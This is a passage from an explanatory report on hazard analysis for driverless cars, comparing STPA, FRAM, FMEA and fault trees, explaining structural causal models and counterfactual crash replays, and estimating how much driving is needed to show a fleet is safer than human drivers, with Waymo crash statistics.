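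Leveson's alternative, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as a problem of control. In this model, an accident happens because something or somebody failed to keep the system's behaviour within safe limits. The reason may be a broken part, a late command, a misleading display or two controllers working against each other. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the model to a design before an accident happens, and a related method applies it to past accidents.

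Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, set out the method in four steps. An analyst might apply them to a driverless taxi carrying a passenger along a fast main road at dusk. Dirt has built up on its lidar, and the car must either carry on or pull over. A lift with a similar problem could usually just stop, but a stationary car on a fast road is itself dangerous, so either choice could kill someone.

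**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. According to the method's official handbook, as quoted by Monkhouse, a loss can involve "something of value to a stakeholder", so it need not be an injury. For the taxi, the analysts choose death or injury to the passenger and death or injury to anyone else. They then list the hazards, which STPA defines as states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. Two examples are the car travelling too fast for the distance it can see and standing where traffic could hit it. Fog or dirt would not count as a hazard, because the designers cannot control the weather, although they can control how fast the car goes in it. The analysts derive a constraint from each hazard, such as that the car must always be able to stop within the distance it can see.

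Next the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls what. The driving software sends commands to the steering and brakes, and the sensors send information back. A remote assistant sees video from the car and can approve a stopping place. Above them, the company sets the rules for when a car may continue with a dirty sensor, and a regulator can restrict the company. Every controller has a "process model", its internal picture of whatever it controls. The software's model includes the state of the lidar, the position of the shoulder and the traffic behind. Diemert and Weber stress that this picture is imperfect and may be wrong.

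**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts ask how each command in the drawing could lead to a hazard. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists the four standard possibilities, which the table shows for the command "pull over".

| How the command could be unsafe | Example for the taxi |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The car continues at 60 mph although the dirty lidar can see only a short distance |
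| It is given when it should not be | The car pulls over on a bridge that has no shoulder |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car moves across before checking for a cyclist on the shoulder |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car stops with its rear half still in the traffic lane |

**Causal scenarios.** The last step is to ask why each of these might happen. For example, the car might move into a cyclist's path because a rear sensor has failed, which an FMEA would find. But the software's picture of the road could also be wrong while every part works. McDermid and colleagues suggest three ways this can happen, and each applies to the taxi. Something relevant may be missing from the picture, for instance because the software has no category for a shoulder that cyclists use during roadworks. The picture may be out of date, because the remote assistant approved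 the stop from video that was four seconds old. Or two pictures may conflict, because the assistant's map shows a closed shoulder as open.

Each scenario leads to a requirement that engineers can build and test. For example, the software might have to reject any approval based on video more than a second old, and check the shoulder with its own sensors before moving onto it.

This procedure can also account for the fog. The unsafe control action is that the car does not brake for a pedestrian, and one causal scenario is that the sensors work normally but report an empty road. Analysts do not have to treat this as a sensor failure, but they still have to think of fog as a possible cause.

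### FRAM and everyday variation

In STPA, the analyst looks for a command that goes wrong. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, the analyst describes the activities that normally get the work done, how much each one varies from day to day, and how they depend on one another. According to McDermid and colleagues, one activity may supply another's input or resources, control it, constrain it or determine its timing. FRAM requires neither a wrong command nor an initiating event.

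Normally, the taxi slows down and requests help, a remote assistant answers within five seconds, and the drivers behind leave a reasonable gap. When it rains, the taxi slows down earlier, and assistants take up to 20 seconds to answer because more cars request help. Drivers in a hurry also follow more closely. Usually the driver behind is patient when the wait is long, and nobody notices anything. One evening these variations coincide, and the taxi crawls for 20 seconds in front of a driver who is too close to stop.

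Hollnagel calls this functional resonance. No step in the story is a failure or the starting point, so an investigator looking for a first cause would have to pick one arbitrarily. The analysis suggests changes that reduce the variation or its effects, such as having more assistants on wet evenings. An STPA team might have found the same problem by asking what happens if the assistant's approval comes too late. FRAM makes the discovery more likely when several small variations combine to cause the problem, because the analyst starts by finding out how the work is usually done.

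FRAM is part of a wider school called resilience engineering, which distinguishes two attitudes to safety. Safety-I tries to ensure that as few things as possible go wrong, while Safety-II tries to ensure that as many as possible go right, including in conditions nobody foresaw. For example, a Safety-I manager investigates the one taxi that stopped badly, while a Safety-II manager also studies the thousand that stopped well and may discover that they depended on an experienced assistant who ignores the official script. McDermid and colleagues say the two are complementary and that Safety-II is useful for systems whose behaviour emerges unpredictably.

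### What happened when researchers compared the methods

STPA and FRAM can represent accidents that fault trees handle badly, but there is little evidence on whether engineers who use these newer methods find more of the real dangers.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran the most carefully controlled comparison considered here. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven and had each group analyse three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a different system each, after two hours' training in each method.

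| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the software safety requirements found | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36 per cent more requirements than FMEA in about 23 per cent more time, but this result is weaker than it looks. The three shares in the first row add up to exactly 1, so they divide up everything the students wrote down rather than measure how much of a complete list each method found. A method could therefore score well by producing many minor requirements. Each group handed in one agreed list per task, so there are only three lists per method. The researchers also took their types of requirement partly from Leveson's own book, which may have favoured her method. The students had little experience of safety analysis,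 so the results apply better to beginners than to professionals.

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher applied STPA and found 22 hazards. Another, who had not seen those results, applied FMEA and found 21.

The lists overlapped much less than those totals suggest. Together they contained 30 distinct hazards. Sulaman and colleagues state that both methods found 13, STPA alone found 9 and FMEA alone found 8, but their hazard-by-hazard table shows 11 for STPA alone. The counts differ because two broad STPA hazards each correspond to two narrower FMEA hazards, so 11 STPA entries match 13 FMEA entries. By the table's count, STPA missed 8 of the 30 hazards and FMEA missed 11, so a company using only one of the methods would have missed more than a quarter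 of them.

STPA explained causes better, identifying delayed and corrupted messages that the FMEA described only loosely or left out. But the two methods found broadly the same types of hazard, including software errors, which some of STPA's supporters had said the older methods could not identify. The study's results do not separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst, because only one person used each method and the FMEA analyst had 20 years' experience in industry, against at most five for the STPA analyst. The study also barely tested STPA's main claimed advantage, finding harm that occurs when every component works, because most of the hazards on both lists involved missing or wrong signals.

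Emergency braking has served as a test case for FRAM too. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) considers all four methods for such a system. It assesses them with a theory of technology acceptance, which researchers normally use to explain why people take up a new tool. This approach is suited to judging whether engineers would find a method practical for automated vehicles, but it cannot show which method would have prevented more crashes. The paper also discusses combining the methods, which fits the small overlap between Sulaman and colleagues' lists.

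Leveson and others compared STPA with the aviation industry's standard safety assessment process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. The result is encouraging, but Leveson invented STPA, so it may partly reflect her skill with the method.

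Other studies applied STPA to automated vehicles without comparing it with another method. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues used it on a fully automated car at the supplier Continental and reported 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016), in *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*, studied vehicles that coordinate by radio and reported 3 accidents, 7 hazards and 98 unsafe control actions. Such counts depend heavily on how finely the analysts divide things up, so the difference doesn't show that Continental's car was 25 times as hazardous. One of the hazards published for that car is that it lost steering control because it received a wrong torque value, which already includes a cause. The Swedish team kept its hazards general, as in "inadequate distance to frontal vehicle",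 and put the detail into later steps.

A better test would compare each method's list with the accidents and near misses that followed. Neither the Stuttgart experiment nor the collision-avoidance study did this.

### Numbers, analysts and objectives

Critics of STPA point out that it gives no probabilities. Sulaman and colleagues note that it has no step for rating risks, whereas FMEA ranks them. A company that has 129 unsafe scenarios and can afford to fix only 40 needs some way to choose which ones, and a regulator cannot check a list of scenarios against a numerical target.

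STPA's defenders can reply that the missing numbers would often be made up. Analysts can't use records of broken parts to estimate the chance that designers forgot about kangaroos, and in the invented fault tree a single wrong assumption about the sensors made the overall risk look about 50 times lower than it was. That is a good argument against false precision, but the company still has to choose. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues therefore grade their STPA hazards with the car industry's existing scheme, which considers how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could control it.

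Autonomy makes that scheme less useful. Oscarsson and colleagues gave every constraint the worst score for controllability, because the vehicle was meant to drive without its driver's help and had no backup system. Most constraints also got the worst scores for severity and exposure. Nearly all therefore ended up in the highest of the four grades, so the grades don't help anyone decide which constraints to prioritize. Structural causal models, which express causal relationships as equations, are one attempt to get more informative numbers.

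STPA's results also depend on who carries it out. Oscarsson and colleagues found most of the method well structured, but they describe the search for causes, its slowest and most repetitive part, as a brainstorming session that ended when nobody could think of any more. A published expert analysis of emergency braking, used as a baseline in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), omits the causal scenarios that this search should produce and the safety requirements that should follow from them.

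Oscarsson and colleagues observe that other methods have drawn the same criticism. It applies to HAZOP, which relies on a team's imagination, and to fault tree analysis, where someone must decide what to include. STPA's four prompts at least make it harder to skip a whole category of unsafe command. They also helped the Swedish team improve its design, because the developers could fix flaws as the analysis exposed them.

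Analysts can also define the system too narrowly when they apply the prompts. Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that used STPA on systems with machine learning, and their table shows that 29 modelled only the system in operation. Such an analysis could find that a car might misjudge an animal's path, but it would be less likely to find that nobody had included the animal in the training data. Qi and colleagues propose extending STPA to treat data collection, training and testing as further control loops, in which people can give wrong instructions or get misleading feedback.

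The most serious objection to STPA is that it also needs stated objectives. McDermid and colleagues include STAMP with fault trees and FMEA among the methods that need a set of objectives to measure the system against. In the taxi example, the analysts listed deaths and injuries on the road as losses. If the car pulled over perfectly but blocked the entrance to a fire station, no row in their table would cover it. None of the hazards they listed includes this outcome, so the semantic gap has moved from the specification to the list of losses.

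This is still progress, because "Nobody should be injured" is much easier to agree on than a full description of correct driving, and people outside the company can read a one-page list of losses and notice what is missing. The local fire service would probably have spotted the problem quickly. However, McDermid and colleagues think that society's wider expectations will change over time, so analysts must keep checking whether a system's objectives still match them.

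The older methods are still needed. In the collision-avoidance study, FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed, and it found more of the component failures. Parts still crack, leak and wear out in an automated car, and a fault tree remains a good way to discover that two supposedly independent sensors share a fuse. Waymo uses both kinds of method. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists fault trees, FMEA and STPA among the techniques available, and describes STPA as possibly better at spotting dangerous interactions, whether they come from a failure or from a deficiency in the intended function. Waymo also developed its own hazard analysis method for the software that chooses how the car behaves.

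Removing the driver increases the need for fault-based analysis. When a sensor fails in an ordinary car, a warning light comes on and the driver decides how to get off the road. A driverless taxi has to reach the shoulder with whatever equipment still works, so its engineers must know in advance which combinations of failures would prevent that.

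## What can formal causal models add to the safety analysis of autonomous vehicles?

To decide which unsafe scenarios to address first, a company has to estimate how much harm each possible change would prevent. Driving records provide some of the evidence, but other factors influenced the speeds that drivers and software chose. People slow down in the rain, for example, so a disproportionate share of slow trips are on wet roads. Causal models account for such factors when estimating what would happen if the company deliberately changed one thing.

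### Observing a slow car and making a car go slowly

Most of this work uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) applies it to road safety. In this theory, a structural causal model consists of variables, equations and a graph. Each equation gives the value of one variable from its direct causes and from background factors that the modeller leaves unexplained. The graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

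A very small model might have three variables, rain, speed and crashes, with arrows from rain to speed, from rain to crashes and from speed to crashes. An arrow represents only a possible influence, so the modeller makes firm claims by leaving arrows out. Here, the modeller claims that a car's speed doesn't affect the rain, and that nothing except rain affects both a car's speed and its chance of crashing.

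An analyst *observes* slow driving by picking out the slow trips from the records. To *set* the speed, the analyst replaces the equation for speed with the value "slow" and leaves the other equations alone. Rain then has no influence on speed but still makes the road slippery. Pearl writes this as do(speed = slow), using notation called the do-operator.

Suppose that rain falls on 20 per cent of trips, and that cars go slowly on 90 per cent of wet trips and 10 per cent of dry ones. The table gives invented figures for 10 million trips.

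| Conditions | Trips | Crashes per 10,000 trips | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, slow | 1.8 million | 2 | 360 |
| Wet, fast | 0.2 million | 12 | 240 |
| Dry, slow | 0.8 million | 1 | 80 |
| Dry, fast | 7.2 million | 4 | 2,880 |

In the raw records, there were 440 crashes in 2.6 million slow trips, or 1.7 per 10,000, and 3,120 crashes in 7.4 million fast trips, or 4.2 per 10,000. The crash rate for slow trips was 40 per cent of the rate for fast trips.

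This comparison is unfair to slow driving, because 69 per cent of the slow trips were wet and under 3 per cent of the fast ones were. The remedy is to take the crash rate for slow trips in each kind of weather and weight it by how common that weather is on *all* trips:

P(crash | do(slow)) = P(crash | slow, wet) × P(wet) + P(crash | slow, dry) × P(dry)

That gives 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.2 crashes per 10,000 trips. The same calculation for fast driving gives 12 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.6. Setting the speed to slow therefore cuts the crash rate to 21 per cent of the fast rate.

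The general version is the adjustment formula, where s runs over every combination of values of the variables that the analyst adjusts for:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) × P(s)

The correction changes the estimated benefit of a speed limit for a fleet. The trips in the table produced 3,560 crashes. If every car went slowly, an analyst would expect about 1,690 crashes using the raw rate, but 1,200 after the adjustment.

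Pearl's back-door criterion determines which variables an analyst may adjust for. The chosen variables must block every path between speed and crashes that starts with an arrow into speed, such as the path through rain, and must not include anything that speed affects. For instance, adjusting for how hard the car braked would hide part of the benefit of going slowly, because slower cars need less braking.

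### Brighter pictures and worse detection

In the rain example, the raw comparison gives the right direction for the effect but the wrong size. Raw comparisons can also favour the worse design. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a camera system that detects objects on the road. With the paper's illustrative probabilities, the system misses 4.8 per cent of objects in bright light and 5.3 per cent in medium light. An engineer might wrongly conclude from these rates that software should brighten every picture.

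Bright light mostly comes with sunshine, and objects are easier to detect in clear weather, so the raw correlation between brightness and detection partly reflects the weather. If only the brightness changes and the mix of weather stays the same, the system misses 5.9 per cent of objects at high brightness and 5.1 per cent at medium. A filter based on the raw correlation raised the overall share of missed objects from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent, whereas one that moved pictures towards medium brightness lowered it to 5.39 per cent. The differences are small and the data are made up, so the example shows that engineers could be misled by the raw correlation, but not how often they are.

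A second example from Gansch and colleagues is more relevant to deciding what to fix first. A car has two sensors, and heavy traffic hides objects from the first and makes the second less reliable. A standard fault tree treats hidden objects and heavy traffic as independent, but the causal graph links them. An engineer who read the correlations as causes would expect missed objects to fall by 60 per cent if nothing were ever hidden. The causal estimate is 49 per cent, because many hidden objects are in heavy traffic, where the second sensor would still be less reliable.

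The graph also lets the engineer trace how heavy traffic causes the car to miss objects. The car is nearly ten times as likely to miss an object in heavy traffic as in light traffic. Traffic's effect on the second sensor alone accounts for 82 per cent of that increase, and its effect through hidden objects alone accounts for 2 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent arises when both effects occur together. A company that can fund only one improvement should therefore improve the second sensor.

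### From a list of conditions to a causal world model

An operational design domain usually starts as a list of conditions for deciding whether a car may drive at a given place and time. The list doesn't describe how its items relate to one another, so it can't be used to work out where a merging lorry and a cyclist will get in each other's way.

An ontology is a formal vocabulary of the things that exist in some domain and the relationships between them. *SOCA* (Butz, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) was a step towards one for automated driving. It is a method for analysing the surroundings of highly automated vehicles using "zone graphs". *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes these graphs as an abstraction of the scenery on which developers can specify the car's intended behaviour consistently.

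The international standard ISO 34502 also uses zone graphs. *Modeling Language for Scenario Development of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that engineers ignore the exact shape of the road and divide it into zones by function. The standard's example of a car merging has nine zones. Engineers then list the options for each relevant factor in a "Zwicky box" so that they can go through the combinations and notice any they have missed.

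Salem and colleagues add rules that let software deduce which manoeuvres are available to a car and detect contradictions. For example, the developer has to write down whether the car should assume that a pedestrian standing near a crossing intends to cross. A reviewer can then dispute that specific assumption, although the rule does not give the probability that the person will step out.

In a Bayesian network, each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values in the graph. In Gansch and colleagues' example, a small object in heavy traffic is largely hidden 27 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a large object in light traffic. Engineers can use these tables together to calculate how likely a dangerous combination is, or to infer what is probably behind the van from what the sensors have detected.

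Engineers can't use an ordinary Bayesian network to predict what a change would do, because its arrows need not run from cause to effect. An arrow from wet roads to rain can represent the same probabilities as one from rain to wet roads, but wetting a road doesn't cause rain. If the arrows run from causes to effects, the network supports the do-operator.

In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) go further by putting the environment, the context and the car's internal condition into one causal model with machine-checkable logical limits. An engineer could then ask when the car may safely continue and, if it may not, what change would restore safety. For a taxi with a dirty lidar at dusk, the answer might be to slow to 30 mph. They aim to narrow the semantic gap by tying each requirement to the conditions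 that make it necessary. They illustrate the method with driving examples. These can show that engineers are able to write such models, but not that cars built with them crash less.

The phrase "world model" more often refers to an AI system's learned picture of its surroundings, which it uses to predict what will happen next, rather than to a formal causal model. Zou (2026) distinguishes the two in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A learned model may capture the correlation between poor visibility and collisions without providing any basis for working out how worsening visibility would itself change the risk. Giving the model the car's own actions as an input isn't enough either. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that recorded data contain the results of only the actions a car took.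 Conclusions about actions it didn't take need explicit causal assumptions.

### Turning the model into requirements and monitors

Koopmann and colleagues describe how to derive an operating rule from a causal model, using slippery roads as an example. They define "slippery" as a friction coefficient of 0.4 or less and measure danger by comparing the steering and braking a car needs with what it has available. Then they check whether the causal graph explains why roads become slippery, and how much low friction increases the danger. If the effect is large, they look for earlier causes that the developer can do something about. The developer can't control the weather but can restrict when its cars operate, so one possible rule is that the car must not operate when at least 10 mm of rain or snow is falling per hour and the temperature is at or below freezing. The last step is to test in the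 model whether the rule reduces the danger.

They contrast this with a rule that the car must always stay five metres from other road users. That rule would reduce the same measure of danger on average, but it would not help a car swerving alone on ice, and it would keep the car needlessly far from parked vehicles.

The modeller also has to choose thresholds carefully. American meteorologists count rain as heavy above 7.6 mm an hour, while Germany's weather service uses 10 mm. If the modeller sets the threshold far too low, the heavy-rain category will include drizzle, which can hide the effect of heavy rain.

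The invented rain model can also yield a requirement for a single component. Suppose the company will accept at most 4 crashes per 10,000 trips in wet or dry weather. Dry trips meet this limit at any speed, but wet trips meet it only if the car goes slowly, so the car needs a monitor that detects a wet road and lowers the speed. If the monitor misses a share m of wet trips and the car drives fast on those, the crash rate per 10,000 wet trips is 2(1 − m) + 12m, or 2 + 10m. To stay within the limit, m can be at most 0.2, so the monitor must detect at least four wet trips in five, which an engineer can test directly. This calculation assumes that the missed trips are typical wet trips. If the monitor failed mainly on dark, greasy roads, where crashes are more likely, it would have to detect a larger share.

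In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) gives a similar structure to requirements for software that learns from examples. Engineers list assumptions about the surroundings and guarantees that the software must meet whenever those assumptions hold. A requirement to "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague. It must specify who counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and how well hidden, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Burton also traces failures backwards from an unsafe action to an error that no later check caught, then to a weakness in the learned model and to a cause such as missing training data. Engineers can act on the links nearest the original cause during design, while run-time monitors act on those nearest the unsafe action.

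A monitor of this kind checks the assumptions as well as the software's output. If engineers validated a car for visibility of at least 100 metres, the car has to detect when visibility falls to 60 and determine how that should affect its speed. Zou warns that the perception software, the simulator, the monitors and the written safety case may each use different limits. A single causal model could at least reveal these differences.

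### Replaying a crash with one thing changed

Investigators usually want to know what would have prevented a particular crash, and average rates can't fully answer that. In the invented example, fast trips on wet roads have 12 crashes per 10,000 and slow trips have 2. Those rates are consistent with either of two explanations for the slow crashes. If the 2 slow crashes would also have happened at high speed, slowing down would have prevented 10 of the 12 fast ones. If they happened only because the car was slow, perhaps because someone ran into the back of it, slowing down would have prevented all 12.

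Gansch and colleagues place such counterfactual questions on the highest of Pearl's three levels, above observing and setting. To answer one, the investigator first uses evidence from the crash to work out the background factors, such as how slippery the road was and when the pedestrian stepped out. The investigator then changes one element of the model and reruns the events with everything else the same.

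Waymo produced a result of this type when it claimed that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl in Santa Monica at about 14 mph, whereas its taxi hit her at under 6 mph. The company kept the approach to the collision the same and replaced its software with a model of a human driver. Because a moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, the simulated human's car would have had more than five times as much energy at impact.

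The car would have stopped before reaching her if it had used the same software but approached at 15 mph, according to the rough calculation in the first section. That result is less flattering to Waymo, which chose the comparison it published. A regulator who receives a replay should therefore ask what the company held fixed and request further runs with other elements changed.

Several changes may each be enough to prevent a crash, so replaying the crash with one of them doesn't settle who was to blame. In Tempe, an attentive operator might have saved the woman's life, and so might software that kept track of her path. The first possibility doesn't show that the software was irrelevant.

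The result of a replay also depends on how the other people in it behave. A recording of the girl's run plays back the same way whatever the car does, although a real child might have reacted to a slower or louder car. The investigator can give the simulated girl a rule for reacting, but then the result depends on that rule too.

### Causes that the records leave out

The analyst could adjust for rain because the records included the weather. Without that information, the analyst would be left with the misleading figure of 40 per cent. An unrecorded cause of both speed and crashes also biases the estimate, and collecting more records of the same kind will not remove the bias.

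Automation makes it easier to estimate the effect of a driving action. Koopmann and colleagues cite a theorem that, if the background factors are independent, an analyst who measures every direct cause of an action can estimate its effect. Nobody can list everything that made a human driver speed up, but a developer can log every input to the driving software. However, those inputs include millions of pixels, so no two trips match, and the analyst still has to decide what to group together.

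Software that always responds the same way to the same conditions creates another difficulty. The figure of 12 crashes per 10,000 wet, fast trips came from drivers who went fast in the rain. If a fleet always slows down in the rain, its records contain no such trips, and no formula can recover from them how often such trips would have ended in a crash.

Experiments avoid bias from hidden causes by assigning the speed at random. Koopmann and colleagues consider such experiments hard to justify on public roads unless the researchers expect the change to reduce danger or leave it unchanged, and other road users can hardly give informed consent. Researchers can experiment freely on test tracks and in simulators, but they then need evidence that the same causes work the same way in real traffic.

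### Loops, adaptation and size

The graph in a structural causal model normally contains no loops, but vehicles in traffic affect each other in loops. For example, a taxi slows, the driver behind gets closer, and the taxi reacts to the driver. Modellers avoid these loops by giving each variable a separate copy for each moment, so that the taxi's speed now affects the gap a second later. At ten updates a second, one variable becomes 200 over 20 seconds. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems* (2024) offers a representation of time that doesn't take up more space as the period lengthens, along with reusable modules and a way to handle a changing set of objects.

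Adaptation, where people change their behaviour in response to the policy under study, is harder to deal with. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that human drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to them. In the rain example, only one dry trip in ten was slow. If every car in the fleet drove slowly on dry roads, other drivers might start overtaking dangerously. If that raised the crash rate for dry, slow trips from 1 to 3 per 10,000, the overall rate for slow driving would be 2.8 instead of 1.2. That is still half the rate for fast driving, and the benefit would vanish only if the dry, slow rate rose to 6.5. The modeller can calculate how much adaptation would cancel a policy's benefit, but can learn how much occurs only from experience on the road.

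Harm can also occur outside what the model covers. Ma and colleagues describe a slightly pushy merge that causes no collision but sets off a wave of braking further back. In a model of one car and its immediate neighbours, the merge would count as a success.

A causal model that includes every relevant condition soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and most would be too rare to estimate a crash rate for. Leaving out arrows from the causal graph reduces the number of combinations an analyst must consider together, but requires stronger assumptions. Koopmann and colleagues instead divide driving into narrower contexts, such as one type of road, and build a simpler model for each. They acknowledge that every added restriction reduces how much of the real world the model covers.

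Someone also has to decide which arrows to draw in the causal graph. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the graph and to take the probabilities from data, because people are poor at estimating probabilities. They have not yet tested their method on data from a real complex system, so its practical benefit remains unproven.

### Guarantees about a model, and behaviour outside it

Dalrymple and colleagues would use world models more ambitiously, as the basis for mathematical guarantees about AI systems, including cars. In their scheme, a world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that holds for the system *relative to the world model*. They argue that testing alone can't give this assurance, because it relies on future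 conditions resembling the tests.

A verifier could prove that a car meets the limit of 4 crashes per 10,000 trips in the rain model, but the proof wouldn't cover ice, because the weather in that model is either wet or dry. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this problem and require the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of danger where feasible. That requirement is extremely hard to meet for a city street. Burton considers it impossible to characterise perfectly even the mix of situations that an automated car will meet. If a modeller errs far enough on the side of danger, for example by assuming that a child may sprint out from behind every van, the car will be provably safe but will barely move.

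The condition also limits what causal models can tell us about complex systems. A causal model records the parts of a system and their interactions, but under the York definition, knowing these is not enough to predict everything a complex system does. Running the model's equations forward can still reveal behaviour that its modellers didn't foresee, such as jams in simulated traffic, but it can't reveal the hazard posed by a kangaroo if the model has no variable for hopping animals. Ma and colleagues likewise point out that better-calibrated probabilities cannot recover a hazard that the model doesn't represent. Causal models therefore depend on methods such as STPA, and on experience, to suggest what they should include.

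Formal causal models make it easier to notice that something is missing from an analysis. Suppose a company introduces a wet-road monitor, and tests confirm that it detects four out of five wet trips. Wet trips then have 7 crashes per 10,000, but the model predicted 4. If the gap is too large to be due to chance, at least one arrow, number or assumption in the model is wrong, and the engineers have a written list of them to check.

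## How much can driving records prove about safety?

If a company predicts 4 crashes per 10,000 trips on wet roads and records 7, its model may be faulty or it may have been unlucky. The company needs many crashes or a great deal of driving to tell which. The worst crashes are so rare that even a large fleet can take years to collect enough evidence about them.

### How far a fleet must drive without a crash

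Suppose human drivers crash at an average rate of r per kilometre, and a company wants to show that its fleet is no worse. The simplest test assumes that the fleet is equally likely to crash on every kilometre and that one crash doesn't make another more likely. The number of crashes then follows a Poisson distribution, and a fleet with the human crash rate would drive d kilometres without a crash with probability e^(−rd).

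The tester asks how far such a fleet would have to go before a clean record became implausibly lucky. At 95 per cent confidence, "implausible" means a probability of 5 per cent:

e^(−rd) = 0.05, so d = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

The mean distance between crashes is 1/r, so the fleet must drive about three times that distance without crashing. One German estimate puts the mean distance between collisions at 3.85 million km, so the fleet would have to drive about 11.5 million km. A hundred cars each driving 300 km a day would take just over a year to cover that distance.

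Showing that a fleet has a lower death rate than the national average takes much longer. The US had 1.02 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the first half of 2026, according to *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026). If each death counts as a separate crash, a fleet would have to drive 294 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. NHTSA (2026) estimated a rate of 1.10 for the whole of 2025, which would require 272 million miles.

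A fleet no better than human drivers would pass this test only one time in twenty, but this does not mean that a fleet that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. Many better fleets would also fail. For example, a fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 294 million miles without a death.

### What happens after a crash

If a vehicle in the fleet crashes, the test can continue, but the fleet must drive farther. It must cover enough distance that a fleet with the human crash rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of having so few crashes.

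| Crashes so far | Distance needed, as a multiple of the human average between crashes | German collisions | US deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 11.5 million km | 294 million miles |
| 1 | 4.74 | 18.3 million km | 465 million miles |
| 2 | 6.30 | 24.2 million km | 617 million miles |
| 5 | 10.51 | 40.5 million km | 1.03 billion miles |
| 10 | 16.96 | 65.3 million km | 1.66 billion miles |

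A company needs far more driving to show a modest improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that showing a 20 per cent reduction in deaths would take 5 billion miles. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Over a distance in which human drivers would have 54 deaths, a fleet 20 per cent safer would have 43 on average. Chance makes a count of 43 vary by about √43, or 6.6, and the test requires a gap of 1.645 times that, or 11 deaths. At the 2026 rate, human drivers take 5.3 billion miles to reach 54 deaths. Even then, the safer fleet would have only about an even chance of passing, because its count could easily exceed 43.

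That calculation uses the bell curve, which works for 43 deaths but not for two. *Automated Driving System Safety* therefore proposes a different method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

Large improvements are much easier to demonstrate than small ones. A fleet with 80 per cent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers has a 55 per cent chance of covering 294 million miles without a death.

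### What the driverless fleets' records show

Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage for such comparisons. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that operators must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most recent large comparison from outside Waymo. It compared about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same areas, excluding motorways. Per million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police, and human drivers had 4.06 crashes that the police recorded. In the table, a ratio of 1 means the two rates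 are equal.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate ÷ human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| No other vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Waymo hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
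| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall result is clear, but the figures for pedestrians and cyclists are consistent with Waymo being either much better or much worse than human drivers. The cyclist figure may make Waymo look less safe than it is, because companies have to report trivial contacts with cyclists that people would seldom report to the police.

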